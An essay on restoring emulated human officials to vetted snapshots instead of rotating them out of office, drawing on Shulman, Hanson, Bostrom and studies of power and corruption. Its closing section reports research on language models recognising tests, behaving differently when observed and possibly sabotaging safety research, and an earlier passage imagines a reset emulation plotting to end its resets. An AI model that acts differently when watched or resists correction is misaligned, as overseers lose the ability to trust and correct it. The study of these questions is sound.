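# Rolling back emulated officials to a vetted snapshot instead of rotating them out of office

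## What a rollback rule is and where the idea comes from

A whole brain emulation is a software model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one yet, but economists and philosophers have written about them since the 1990s because a person running as software would differ from other people in ways that matter for work, law and government. One difference is that an operator could save the emulation's state, let it run for a year, and then restore the saved state, undoing that year's changes to the emulation.

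Several writers have suggested regularly returning emulations in sensitive jobs to an earlier state, so that they never have time to become disloyal. A rollback rule would extend the idea to emulated officials, meaning emulations that hold public or institutional power. At set intervals, the official would return to a state that others had tested and approved. Constitutions have long limited how many years one person may serve, partly out of fear of what power does to people. A rollback rule is meant to address the same fear while keeping the same person in office.

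### Emulation, copying and saving

*A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) distinguishes simulation, which only matches outward behaviour, from emulation, which recreates the internal architecture that produces the behaviour. By this definition, a chatbot trained on all of someone's letters would still be a simulation, even if it imitated the writer very well.

The economist Robin Hanson has examined the social consequences of emulation at greatest length, in *The Age of Em* (2016). He writes that an operator can copy an emulation onto spare hardware, and that the copy starts with the same memories and mental habits as the original, then diverges as the two have different experiences. Emulations can also run at different speeds. One that runs a thousand times faster than a living brain experiences nearly three years in a calendar day. The time an emulation experiences is called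 its subjective time.

Saving an emulation works much like saving any running program. An operator briefly pauses the emulation and writes out every quantity its next step depends on: which neurons connect to which, how strongly, and what each cell is doing at that instant. Loading the resulting file, called a snapshot, restarts the emulation from that moment. The person will remember life up to the snapshot and nothing since, even if ten years have passed. Hanson expects storage to be cheap enough for an emulation to save an archive copy every five subjective minutes.

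Emulated officials are a long way off. As of October 2025, Schons counted eleven complete wiring diagrams of nervous systems, nine from worms and two from fruit flies. Whole-brain models existed for the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, mammals had only partial ones, and Schons considered none of them fully accurate. The worm has only about 300 neurons and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but its digital versions still do little and often do it wrongly. At human scale, researchers have run a basic brain model, not based on any particular person, on about 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of real-time speed.

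Most of the news in 2026 has been about the fly. In September an international team presented the first complete wiring map of a male fly's central nervous system, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *See a map of the male fruit fly brain*, credit the map to the Janelia research campus, Google and partners. In March the company Eon Systems had shown a fly brain model driving a virtual body, though its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the work as "very much a work-in-progress". The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how simplified such models are. The 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues has a unit for every neuron in the fly's brain but ignores differences in cell shape and the dynamics of the chemicals that carry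 signals between cells. It still let them predict which neurons respond to a given stimulus, which is impressive for wiring alone.

Eon used deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model until its behaviour scores well, to join the components of its fly model. In The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, the researcher Brunton cautions that this method can capture fly behaviour very well even when the underlying model is biologically unrealistic. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the brain model is accurate, which matters to anyone who would someday have to certify an emulated person. A Stanford initiative of November 2026 aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, and its researchers expect to spend five years gathering the training data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports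 doubts about whether such a twin is achievable and how useful it would be.

Learning is the gap that matters most for a rollback rule. Schons counts the full growth and pruning of neural connections among the minimum requirements for a faithful emulation. A model whose connections never changed would carry almost nothing from one month into the next, so holding office could not corrupt it or teach it the job.

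The main reason to put emulated people in positions of trust is that emulating a human brain would also reproduce its values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of whether institutions could keep the same goals for millions of years, treats emulation as one straightforward way to build a general AI that shares its makers' goals in great detail. Testers could also examine an emulated candidate far more thoroughly than any living one by running thousands of copies through thousands of situations.

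The sceptical case is strong, and the same three writers make part of it. They expect newly designed AI to arrive before emulation and to allow more control over its goals. They add that copies of one human may each pursue their own happiness, and that humans drift in ways a designed system need not. Alcohol, hormones and lost sleep change a living person's judgement while barely changing the brain's wiring, so an emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might pass for the original and have a weaker conscience. The earliest scans, on Hanson's account, would also destroy the brain they copied, whereas living officials with good software are available now. For the next couple of decades the sceptics are probably right. A rollback rule is meant for a world where emulation works and people would rather trust a copied human than a purpose-built machine.

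### Rollback and the measures that resemble it

A rollback stops an emulated official and restarts it from a vetted snapshot, which examiners have tested and approved for this use. The restarted official remembers nothing that happened after the snapshot. The official's experience between one rollback and the next is called a run, and the official who begins a new run is the successor of the one who finished the last. A rollback resets only the official's mind, so the successor has to deal with the decisions, promises and enemies its predecessors made.

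A rollback is meant to undo drift, which is change in an official's values or conduct that the official, as vetted, would not have endorsed. Drift is hard to tell apart from honest learning, and a rollback removes both without distinguishing between them.

Rotation, the ordinary constitutional remedy, puts a different person in the post after a fixed or limited time. The new officeholder has different values and blind spots, and the old one leaves with a full memory of the job. A rollback rule keeps the same person in the post indefinitely, with the same blind spots, so there is no former officeholder who remembers the job.

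Pausing an emulation just stops its clock. An official who resumes after a pause has every grudge and every friendship intact.

An engineer might instead try to edit the emulation, deleting one memory or weakening a growing taste for flattery while leaving the rest of the mind alone. That would take detailed knowledge of where and how a brain stores such things, and Hanson assumes that brains will stay too poorly understood for more than a limited set of tweaks. Restoring a saved file takes no such knowledge, which I suspect explains much of rollback's appeal to people who have thought about emulations. But it erases useful experience along with the harmful.

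Rollback most resembles deleting a surplus copy, and the two are easy to confuse. Hanson imagines emulations that make short-lived copies of themselves, which he calls "spurs", at the start of a working day and end them when the task is done. The original carries on with its own memories of that day, whereas after a rollback no original carries on. Unless someone has archived the official's final state so that it can be run again later, the run survives only in records and in other people's memories.

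"Restarting the official" and "deleting the official and starting a fresh copy of the snapshot" describe the same operation on the hardware. Writers on the subject use both descriptions, and the moral question looks rather different depending on which one a reader sees first.

### Workers, police and treaty monitors

Carl Shulman gave the fullest early statement of the idea in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), where he asked what competition would favour once minds could be copied like files. He concluded that it would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for the group's shared aims. His first argument was about productivity. An employer could save an emulated worker at peak alertness, start a copy whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy afterwards.

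Shulman noticed that the same method can also establish trust. All copies of one saved state start out with the same loyalties, so testers can put some of them through psychological examinations and staged situations, and watch the software as it runs, to learn what the others will be like. This becomes less reliable over time, because the copies have different experiences and their values may diverge. Shulman therefore proposes that the copies consent to being deleted after a limited period, before that can happen.

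He then applies the remedy to government. Copies of tested saved states could staff an entire army, bureaucracy or police force, with a fresh copy replacing each old one after a short period of work, "preventing ideological drift". He acknowledges that such a force might uphold either a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent tyranny. For treaty monitoring, he describes a more elaborate arrangement in which two powers that distrust each other would form joint inspection teams from copies of each side's members, restrict them to short public messages, and revert them regularly to saved states. A country can let the inspectors in because they will not remember its secrets and so cannot use them to help an attack. An official under a rollback rule would forget in the same way, which is much less attractive when a court or a parliament may later want to ask what the official knew.

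Shulman called the paper a very brief sketch, and the resets take up only a few sentences of it. He does not estimate how fast an emulation's values would change or say how short a "short period" has to be. The argument also depends on copies not minding being replaced. He writes that self-concerned individuals would prefer to escape. Many people who seek high office are self-concerned.

A short online discussion, in which one participant quoted Shulman's paper, came closer to the case of a powerful individual. It concerned a "Gandhi-Einstein", an ethical and brilliant scientist whom engineers would emulate, run at very high speed, and send to take over the world for its own good. The emulation would return to its starting state every subjective hour, and could leave the next run only a virtual book or library. Participants thought the resets were meant to protect against the effects of power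 on a person. They also raised most of the obvious difficulties: an hour leaves little time to read the library and add to it, a resentful run might leave a plan for ending the resets, and the scheme might amount to mass murder. Others said they would volunteer. The comments were quick and nobody developed them, but this is the one early text that combines great power, regular resets and a written handover.

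In a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) on economies of emulated workers, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed resets as a way to cut labour costs. An employer might find it cheaper to erase a tired emulation at the end of the day and load the saved state of a rested one than to pay for the tired one to sleep. The worker would lose all memory of the day, and how much that matters depends on the job. A shop assistant may need to remember new facts for only twenty minutes, but someone who forgot the previous pages every morning could not easily write a book.

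Bostrom then added security as a reason. Employers might run emulations in sensitive positions only for limited periods and often reset them to a carefully vetted state, so that they could not develop subversive plans. He gives a strong short argument for this in a note. Testers can tempt an emulation repeatedly from the same starting state and become confident about how it will behave, but the tests become a less reliable guide as the emulation moves further from that state. The passage seems to have attracted little attention. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's summary of these pages, covers the security resets only under "various other reasons" for short lives, and much of the discussion underneath is about wages, slavery and the rights of copies.

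Hanson also starts with the work copies can do, such as policing. A short-lived copy can study private information and report only the violations it finds. He expects rulers, who outlast these copies, to place them in high-trust roles as well.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write that resetting a digital mind is trivial, but that "constantly resetting every system isn't compatible with acting competently in the world". They suggest that systems whose tasks need little context could often return to a well-tested state. Systems that must build up experience would keep it, while more reliable, less experienced systems supervise and repeatedly test them. For a high-stakes decision, the institution might also start up a completely reset mind, tell it only what it needs to judge the case, and ask for its opinion. They mainly discuss AI systems, and warn that frequently resetting human minds would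 raise severe ethical problems.

Running an office takes a lot of context, so this scheme would seem to put officials among the systems that are supervised rather than frequently reset. But the objection is to constantly resetting every system. It leaves open whether one official could be rolled back once a year, or once every five years, and still do the job tolerably well.

These texts describe parts of a rollback rule: a tested starting state, a limited run, a written handover, and supervision for whatever a reset cannot affect. None of them sets out a scheme for the holder of a high office, and nobody seems to have published a detailed one. The idea was developed for workers and enforcers, who have employers or commanders more powerful than they are to keep the snapshot and want the reset to go ahead. The head of an institution may be more powerful than anyone who could order a reset.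 A police force can reset a few officers at a time while their colleagues carry on, but an office with one head loses all of that head's experience at once.

### An emulated head of a licensing agency

Suppose a country has an agency that decides which companies may run chemical plants. Its head is an emulation of an experienced regulator. Examiners test and approve the emulation before it takes office, then save a snapshot on the morning of its first day. The law requires technicians to restore the head to that same snapshot at set intervals. Say for now that the interval is a year and that the head runs at ordinary human speed, so a year in office is also a year of subjective time. The agency's staff are living people who stay on after each restoration.

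During the first run, the head learns that one inspector's reports are unreliable and starts checking them. It also comes to like the director of one company, who always submits tidy applications and is pleasant to talk to at conferences. By autumn, that company's applications get fewer questions than they should.

On the last day of the year, the technicians stop the head and restore the snapshot. The next morning, the successor starts what feels like its first day in the job. It has no fondness for the director and knows nothing about the inspector. It finds a handover record, which is the authorised information passed from one run to the next, and several hundred licences that it signed but doesn't remember signing.

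## Checking whether rollback does what rotation does

Restoring the snapshot removed the agency head's fondness for a company director because the fondness had developed during the run. The rule therefore assumes that power changes people gradually, so that a tested official serves well for a while before the damage sets in. But power might change people almost at once, and then the successor would change just as quickly. Or the official might have been untrustworthy from the beginning and lacked the opportunity to show it, in which case the technicians would restore an untrustworthy official every year.

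### How quickly power changes people

Corrupt officials are weak evidence that power corrupts, since corrupt people may be keener to get into office. Assigning power at random can avoid this problem. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this with 478 business students in Switzerland, 162 of whom became leaders. Each leader decided anonymously how to split money with followers in the same room. A leader could keep the default split, give up a little so that everyone got the same, or take more. Taking more was wasteful by design, because followers lost six points for every five the leader gained.

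Leaders had either one follower or three, and some in each group had a fourth option that paid the leader far more and hurt the followers far more. The predicted probability that a leader took more than the default was 0.39 with one follower and no fourth option, about 0.6 with either three followers or the fourth option, and 0.78 with both.

Each leader made a single decision in a session of about fifteen minutes, so any effect of power on these students was immediate. Some of the effect may not have been a change in the person. Leaders with the fourth option were tempted by a larger payoff, and taking from three people costs each of them less than taking the same amount from one, which probably feels less bad.

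The second experiment gave leaders more time to change. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader would choose, and only 3.3% said the leader should take more. Then 168 leaders each made fifteen decisions in three stages of five. For 72 of them, the researchers added two followers at the second stage and the very harmful option at the third. The other 96 kept one follower and the original options throughout.

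Most of the leaders who had said a responsible leader should not take more did so anyway. Among these leaders, 46.8% of the low-power group never took more in the last two stages, compared with 19.4% of the high-power group. The predicted chance that a high-power leader would take more in all five rounds of a stage rose from 0.20 to 0.25 to 0.39, while for low-power leaders it stayed at about 0.14.

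Bendahan and colleagues describe this as corruption growing over time, and possibly a slippery slope. But the high-power leaders got worse as the researchers gave them more power, while the low-power leaders played just as many rounds and did not get worse. The high-power leaders seem to have been responding to how much power they had, rather than how long they had held it. A group with full powers for all fifteen rounds would have helped separate the two explanations, but the experiment had none. If the amount of power is what matters, a restored official with the same powers would face the same temptation on its first day.

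Some of the evidence also points to character that was present from the start. Leaders who had scored low on honesty, or who had behaved selfishly in an earlier game, were already taking more in the first stage. More than half of the low-power leaders broke their word at least once, though they had no extra power to corrupt them. The conduct of high-power leaders worsened about as much whether they had scored high or low on honesty. The effect of power on the growth in selfish choices was more than twice as large among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone. Testosterone levels differ between people in a fairly stable way (two measurements correlated at 0.85). An emulation accurate enough to be worth appointing would presumably include something equivalent, and each restoration would bring it back.

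Mead et al. (2018) suggest how this might happen. Not everyone misuses power, and they propose that power feeds narcissism, especially a sense of entitlement, most strongly in people with high testosterone. A predisposition like that falls between my two unwelcome cases, since the person seems fine until they gain power and then changes quickly.

The best-known psychological experiment on power has replicated poorly. Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked people to recall a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them, and then to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. People who had recalled having power more often drew the E so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them. Galinsky and colleagues took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. When Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk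 (2017) repeated the work in person and online, in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, only their American online sample leaned in the expected direction. Their overall odds ratio was 0.85, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33, so the data were compatible with an effect in either direction or none. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists another attempt, with nearly 3,000 participants, as failed. It found a difference between the groups of 0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.77 in the original.

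Lammers, Dubois, Rucker and Galinsky (2017) argue that whether recalling power affects people depends on how easily the memory comes to mind. They may be right, but an effect that fragile is a poor model for what ten years in a ministry does to someone.

Meta-analyses give mixed results. Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples from 95 articles and found that power goes with more unethical behaviour, while status, the respect a person gets from others, goes with less. High office usually brings both. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 48 papers with 14,871 participants and found that a temporary feeling of power had no significant overall effect on how helpful or generous people were. The method of inducing the feeling made no difference, which counts against the explanation that imagined power is too weak to corrupt and only real power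 does. The effect did depend on whether other people could see the behaviour and on what kind of appeal participants were answering.

None of these experiments could show a change that takes years, because no laboratory can put someone in charge of a country for a decade. People mostly cite hubris syndrome as evidence of such a change. David Owen, a doctor who became British foreign secretary, and Jonathan Davidson, a psychiatrist, proposed it in 2009 after looking at American presidents and British prime ministers over a hundred years. They described it as a pattern of excessive self-regard and lost contact with reality that leads to bad decisions. They reserved the diagnosis for people who developed the pattern after holding substantial power for some time, and regarded it as an acquired personality disorder, whereas ordinary personality disorders start in adolescence or early adulthood.

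This is the change a rollback rule is supposed to deal with, and the evidence for it is thin. Owen and Davidson worked from the historical record of a few dozen leaders. Nobody had tested those leaders before they took office, so what looks like a new trait may be an old one that subordinates had stopped restraining. The study also had no comparison group of equally ambitious people who never got power. Owen (2010), in *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen*, acknowledged that he and Davidson did not know how the syndrome relates to narcissistic personality disorder, which is a lifelong condition.

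In the same speech, Owen said that the syndrome tends to fade once the person loses power. That could mean that the change in the leader's mind is real but reversible, or that flattery, deference, and staff who had learned not to argue were keeping it going. The difference matters because a rollback does nothing to the leader's surroundings. Colleagues may argue with a newly elected minister for the first few months, but an emulated official in its tenth run would return, with a newcomer's mind, to staff who had spent nine years learning to agree with it. It might become self-important faster than it did the first time.

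Of the three possibilities, rollback helps only with slow change, which has the weakest evidence behind it. It's still reasonable to believe in slow change, because people do seem to change in long-held jobs, and the lack of good data mostly reflects how hard it would be to collect. But a designer should not assume that slow change accounts for most of the harm powerful people do. Examiners would have to find quick change and bad character before approving the snapshot.

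### What rotation is for

Rotation has always been meant to do more than guard against what office does to one person. According to Coviello and Gagliarducci's *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (2017), ancient Greeks and Romans rotated their most important elective offices to keep power from becoming entrenched. Thomas Jefferson wanted members of the Continental Congress to rotate because of the danger to American freedom from "continuing too long in office", and Andrew Jackson later wanted the same for bureaucrats.

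Rotation does at least six useful things. It limits how much holding office can change any one person, breaks up private relationships between officials and the people they deal with, and ends entrenchment, where a person becomes hard to remove because the institution has grown around them. It also brings in someone with different blind spots, lets another person see the predecessor's files, and gives more people a turn in office.

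Rollback can limit slow changes in an official's mind at least as well as rotation can, and it may do better. A legislature could restore its chief regulator to a snapshot every six months, but it could hardly appoint a new person that often. Rollback also removes the effects of the official's time in office since the snapshot, while a former president who returns after a break still carries the effects of the first term.

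Still, the two remedies work differently even here. According to The Psychologist's summary of their paper, Owen and Davidson put most of their immediate hope in political arrangements such as the two-term limit on American presidents, and in a climate where leaders have to answer for their actions. A term limit removes the power on which they think the syndrome depends, while rollback removes the effects of that power and then restores the official to it.

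### Breaking up private relationships

A corrupt deal needs trust, because neither side can go to court if the other cheats. Rotation makes that trust harder to build, which is why the German federal government adopted regular staff rotation in sensitive posts in 1998. In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) set out to test whether it would work.

He had students play thirty rounds of a game in pairs, one as a firm and one as an official. The firm could offer the official up to nine talers, the game's currency, and the game tripled any amount the official accepted. The official then made an honest decision or a manipulated one. A manipulated decision gave the firm 20 talers more than an honest one, cost the official 6, and took 3 from each of the sixteen other people in the session. Every accepted bribe also carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose everything they had earned. In one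 version the same two people played together throughout. In the other, the computer shuffled the pairs every round, so nobody knew whom they were facing.

Shuffling cut the average bribe offered from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of manipulated decisions from 43.3% to 14.3%. Officials who were offered a bribe also did less in return. The published version, Abbink's *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004), has the same conclusion.

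One detail of the design suggests that restoring the same official might have had the same effect. The computer shuffled players only within undisclosed groups of three firms and three officials, so each firm kept meeting the same three officials without recognising them. It was enough for the benefit that players could not tell who was who, which is roughly what a loss of memory does, and no new people were needed.

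The experiment is an imperfect match for rollback because in it both sides lost track of each other. After a rollback, the official doesn't recognise the firm, but the firm still recognises the official. Abbink's three reasons for expecting rotation to work are a useful way to check whether rollback does the same.

He expected officials to be less tempted if they could not look forward to further bribes from the same firm. An official starting a one-year run can look forward to a year of them. This changes only near the end of the run, and how officials behave near a known end date is a separate problem.

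He also expected firms to trust officials less, because an official who won't meet the firm again has less reason to keep a bargain. Rollback has some of this effect. A firm that pays in December for a licence in February would get nothing if the official were reset in between, because the official would not know it owed anything. Deals that span a reset become very risky for the firm, unless somebody on the staff remembers them and has a share in them.

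His last reason was that firms would find an unfamiliar official harder to predict. Rollback instead makes the official easier to predict, because each run starts the same person from the same state. After three runs, a firm knows which arguments work and probably which favours the official will accept in the first month.

Later experiments point to the same weakness. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* reports that, in both countries, participants playing officials were less likely to do what a briber wanted when they were matched with strangers, and more likely to just keep the money. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) tested rotation with officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation left the share of firms offering bribes unchanged, but officials accepted fewer bribes and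 so made fewer bad decisions. In both experiments, much of the benefit comes from officials behaving differently towards people they don't expect to meet again, whereas an emulated official would expect to meet the same firms all year.

Adding a third group to the fixed and shuffled pairs would settle the question. In this group, each firm would keep the same official for thirty rounds, but the official, unlike the firm, would forget all earlier rounds after every ten. Human players can't forget on request, but the experimenter could bring in a new person at each reset and tell the firm everything the previous official had done. The new person wouldn't have the same character, but the results would still show the effect of a one-sided loss of memory. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

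In some developing countries corruption may cost 30% or more of customs revenue, according to U4, an anti-corruption resource centre, and many customs services respond with a cruder remedy, moving officers between offices at regular intervals. This separates officers from their local contacts but leaves their memories and habits intact. Rollback does almost the opposite, since a restored official forgets its contacts but stays where they can find it. An agency worried about bribery should probably both restore the official and move it to cases that involve different firms.

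### Ending entrenchment

The best field evidence on long tenure comes from Italian town halls. Because mayors who survive several elections differ from those who don't, Coviello and Gagliarducci compared towns where the sitting mayor barely won with towns where the sitting mayor barely lost. Luck decides many such races, so the two groups of towns should be alike, except that one has experienced mayors and the other has new ones. The comparison covered 12,687 of about 28,000 auctions in which firms competed for public works between 2000 and 2005.

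One more term for the mayor reduced the number of bidders by 11.5%. The winning discount below the town's maximum price fell by 5.7%, so an average project of 540,000 euros cost about 3,400 euros more. The largest share of a term's contracts won by any one firm rose by about a quarter. Local firms also seemed to win more often, but that result was no longer statistically significant with the full set of controls.

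The paper checks this with a second method. A law of March 1993 limited mayors to two terms but did not count terms that had begun earlier, so a mayor first elected just before the law could serve one more term than a mayor first elected just after it. By this method, an extra term cut the number of bidders by 16.7% and the discount by 9.9%. An extra term also delayed the completion of works by about a month and, in most of the paper's estimates, raised prices for standard goods. This suggests that the higher prices are not simply experienced mayors paying a bit more for contractors they know to be good.

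These numbers compare a mayor who stayed with a different person who took over. We can't use them to estimate what a rollback would save, because a rollback would restore the same mayor to the first day of the first term.

Whether rollback does what rotation does depends on why the auctions got worse. Coviello and Gagliarducci favour collusion as the explanation, and they sketch a model in which each mayor is either willing to collude or not before taking office, and never changes. Each term, a willing mayor meets another firm at random, and they make a deal if the firm is also willing. Suppose that three firms in ten are willing. The chance that a willing mayor has found a partner is then 30% after one term, 51% after two and 66% after three. The auctions get steadily worse even though the mayor's values stay the same.

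In that world there is no drift for a rollback to undo. Restoring a willing mayor from the snapshot leaves the town with a willing mayor. The rollback erases the mayor's knowledge of which firm is willing, but the firm still knows about the mayor and can call again. Rotation gives the town a different mayor, who may well be honest.

The evidence is also consistent with an explanation more favorable to rollback. An honest mayor might slowly become friends with a builder, as the agency head did with the company director, and gradually stop asking hard questions. Both explanations predict fewer bidders and more repeat winners, and the auction records don't show the mayors' motives. A rollback would probably recover some of the loss if the mayors became friendly with builders, but it would recover very little if they were crooked from the start.

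Even in the kinder story, rollback would leave part of the damage in place, because other people would be unchanged. An Italian mayor appoints the manager who runs the auctions. In the towns where the researchers could identify the managers, the busiest one handled about 60% of the auctions in an average term, and this share rose by roughly a fifth with each extra term the mayor served. The researchers take this as a sign that new mayors tend to bring in new managers and long-serving mayors keep the ones they have. A restored mayor would still have the old manager, who would remember who the town hall's friends are.

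The same goes for everything else a run leaves behind. Suppose that during the first year the agency head promoted a deputy who also likes the tidy company, introduced a fast track for firms with clean paperwork, and promised the industry association two weeks' notice of inspections. After the rollback, the deputy still has the job, the fast track is still in the rulebook, and the association still expects the agency to keep its promise. The successor has to run an agency shaped by the preferences of a slightly worse version of itself.

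The restored official may also be less suspicious of that arrangement than a stranger would be. A new head who finds an odd rule in the files will doubt the judgment of whoever wrote it, but a restored one who finds its own signature on the rule will probably assume there was a good reason. Since it has the same tastes as its predecessor, it will quite likely get on with the deputy too.

A legislature can deal with much of this. It could make the head's senior appointments lapse at each rollback unless an outside body confirms them, put an end date on rules the head makes alone, and rotate the living managers on a different schedule from the head's rollbacks. These measures would make sense with a living official too. Rollback makes them more necessary, because an official who can be restored indefinitely has no natural end to its career, and a parliament that trusts the resets may see no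 reason to impose one.

### Putting a different person in the post

Everyone fails to notice some things. Suppose one in five qualified regulators underrates the fire risk at battery plants, perhaps after a career spent on oil refineries. Over five terms, the expected number of terms under a head who misses the danger is one with either rotation or rollback. But if five heads are chosen independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about one in three thousand, compared with one in five if a single head is restored four times.

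That overstates the advantage of rotation somewhat, since successive heads often come from the same firms and university courses. Even after a reasonable correction for this, rotation spreads mistakes out so that somebody eventually finds them, while rollback concentrates them in the cases where the snapshot has a gap. Some hazards also get worse the longer people ignore them. Neglecting battery plants for five consecutive terms could do far more than five times the harm of neglecting them for one.

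It is fair to reply that a new person can be worse. A country with an excellent, thoroughly tested regulator takes a risk whenever it appoints somebody else, and rollback lets it keep the excellent one. This would be a strong argument if examiners could be very sure of their snapshot. But they would be testing mainly for the faults they had thought of, and such tests tend to miss blind spots.

Rotation also brings in someone new to read the files, often from a rival party or faction with a motive to find wrongdoing. Rollback does this only in part. The restored official doesn't remember why it was lenient with the company, has no guilty knowledge to protect, and judges by the standards the examiners approved. If it were shown a year of the company's applications next to those of its competitors, it might well be appalled. But it has less reason to look, and more reason to keep quiet about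 what it finds, because its own name is on the licences and newspapers are unlikely to distinguish between runs. If its predecessor went wrong through a gap in judgement rather than friendship, it will read the same file and see nothing wrong. A different person should audit the files at the end of each run, whatever the restored official does with them.

A legislature could recover some of these benefits by combining the two remedies. It could approve snapshots of three different regulators and have them take turns, each returning to its own vetted state when its turn ends. Successive heads would have different blind spots, and a different person would read the files each turn, while the resets would still keep any one official from accumulating slow changes. Outsiders would also find it harder to learn to predict three officials than one. The drawbacks are that the agency has to test three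 snapshots and that each head starts its turn further out of date.

The last function of rotation is to share out office, which gives more citizens a turn at governing and lets a group that has never held a post see one of its own in it. People who value this do so regardless of how well the officials perform. Rollback contributes nothing to it and may make exclusion easier to defend, because the usual complaint about someone who won't leave is that power has corrupted them, and the government can answer that it restores the official to the vetted snapshot every year. Sharing office also has a practical benefit. Under rotation, a country builds up a stock of people who have run the licensing agency and could do so again in an emergency. After twenty years of restoring the same regulator, it would have none, and if examiners then found a serious fault in the snapshot, it would have to hand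 the agency to someone who had never done the job.

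## Choosing, testing and renewing the snapshot

A country that restores the same regulator from a snapshot for twenty years depends heavily on that snapshot. Examiners have to catch bad character, a tendency to change quickly and blind spots before they approve it, because rolling back won't remove them.

### When to save the candidate

Shulman suggested saving an emulated worker's state regularly so that the employer could later pick the moment of peak productivity. Examiners could likewise save a candidate's state every week during training and choose among the files. A suitable state would come from the weeks between the end of training and the first real decision, because one from early in training would leave every successor to learn the job from scratch, and one from after the candidate took office would include any changes that holding power had already caused.

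A snapshot taken on the morning of the first day in office, like the licensing agency's, preserves the candidate's nerves, tiredness and elation, and every successor will start with them. An ordinary day two weeks earlier would probably be better. Hanson expects most emulations to work near a subjective age of peak productivity, which he puts at 50 or more. An official of that age also has a long record for examiners to check.

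Hanson's reply to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias), points out a drawback of relying on one saved version. Copies that adapt to different tasks may have no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind, and the version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. The agency could approve a second snapshot trained for emergencies, but training changes a mind, so examiners would have to test it separately.

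Before saving the snapshot, examiners should tell the candidate about the rollback rule and the testing. Every test copy and every successor will then wake with the same last memory, so a copy can't tell from that memory whether it is about to run a real agency or a simulated one.

### Testing someone who has never held power

Shulman only named his testing methods, and *AGI and Lock-in* develops them further. Testers would place copies in situations that the job might bring, with far more crises and suspicious colleagues than real life contains. They could also hold many thousands of conversations with a human emulation, using a different partner for each copy. Some copies would be relaxed and others under great stress, some would be on drugs or have altered brain chemistry, and some would live for years in one environment or another. Meanwhile, software trained on brain activity would estimate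 whether each copy was lying, what it was feeling and what it was thinking about. The three writers expect the conversations alone to give an excellent understanding of a person's goals. (Whether anyone may do this to a copy of a person is a separate matter, and a serious one.)

For the licensing agency, examiners would build a simulated agency, with staff, files and charming company directors, and put copies of the candidate in charge. They should also run a second group of copies that do the same work without the final say. Because both groups start as the same mind, a consistent difference between them comes from the power to decide. Examiners can also easily add the group that Bendahan and colleagues lacked, one that holds full powers throughout. If the copies with full powers start favouring friends in the first week, the candidate changes too quickly for a rollback to help, but a rollback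 might help if they hold out until the third year.

To see slow change, though, examiners have to continue the simulation for at least as long as a run. Butler and Finelli (1991) argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that if the failure rate of an aircraft program changes over time, testers have to put the program into the states it would reach at different points in its mission and test it in each one. An official nine months into a run likewise needs its own tests.

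Simulated power may also lack whatever makes real power corrupting. Zhu, He and Sun's meta-analysis found no overall effect from a temporary feeling of power, and a copy that doubts whether any real firm depends on its signature may feel little power at all. Examiners could partly address this by giving the candidate a small real office first. States saved during the first run provide better evidence, because they come from an official who really held the office. Examiners can copy the head as it was in month nine, offer it a staged bribe and see how it responds. This is a good reason to treat the first run as provisional and test its saved states before approving the snapshot for long-term use.

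### When the copy recognises the test

A candidate that behaves well only when it thinks examiners are watching could pass any number of tests. The best evidence on whether candidates could recognize a test comes from language models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 413 records of tests mixed with 333 records of real use, and asked which were which. Given a random record of each kind, the models had a 76% to 89% chance of rating the test record as more likely to be a test, where guessing would give 50%. Within each developer's family of models, the newest did best.

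Li and colleagues note that a model recognising a test may behave well because it is being observed, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has consequences. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers raised or lowered a model's awareness of being tested. In one, the effect varied in size and direction from model to model. In another, on open models that reason in writing, adding or removing the thought that they were being tested barely changed their answers. So if a copy suspects it is being tested, examiners can't correct for that by lowering its score.

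Making the test more realistic helps up to a point. The UK AI Security Institute built a detailed imitation of an AI company's coding tools to find out whether models would sabotage safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that, on ordinary tasks, three of Anthropic's Claude models could hardly tell the imitation from real use, and the best was right only 62% of the time. When the task offered a chance of sabotage, models still found it more test-like than real work. The researchers therefore separate suspicion caused by a badly made setting, which testers can fix, from suspicion caused by the task. They think the second kind may be unavoidable, because models have rarely held such high-stakes roles.

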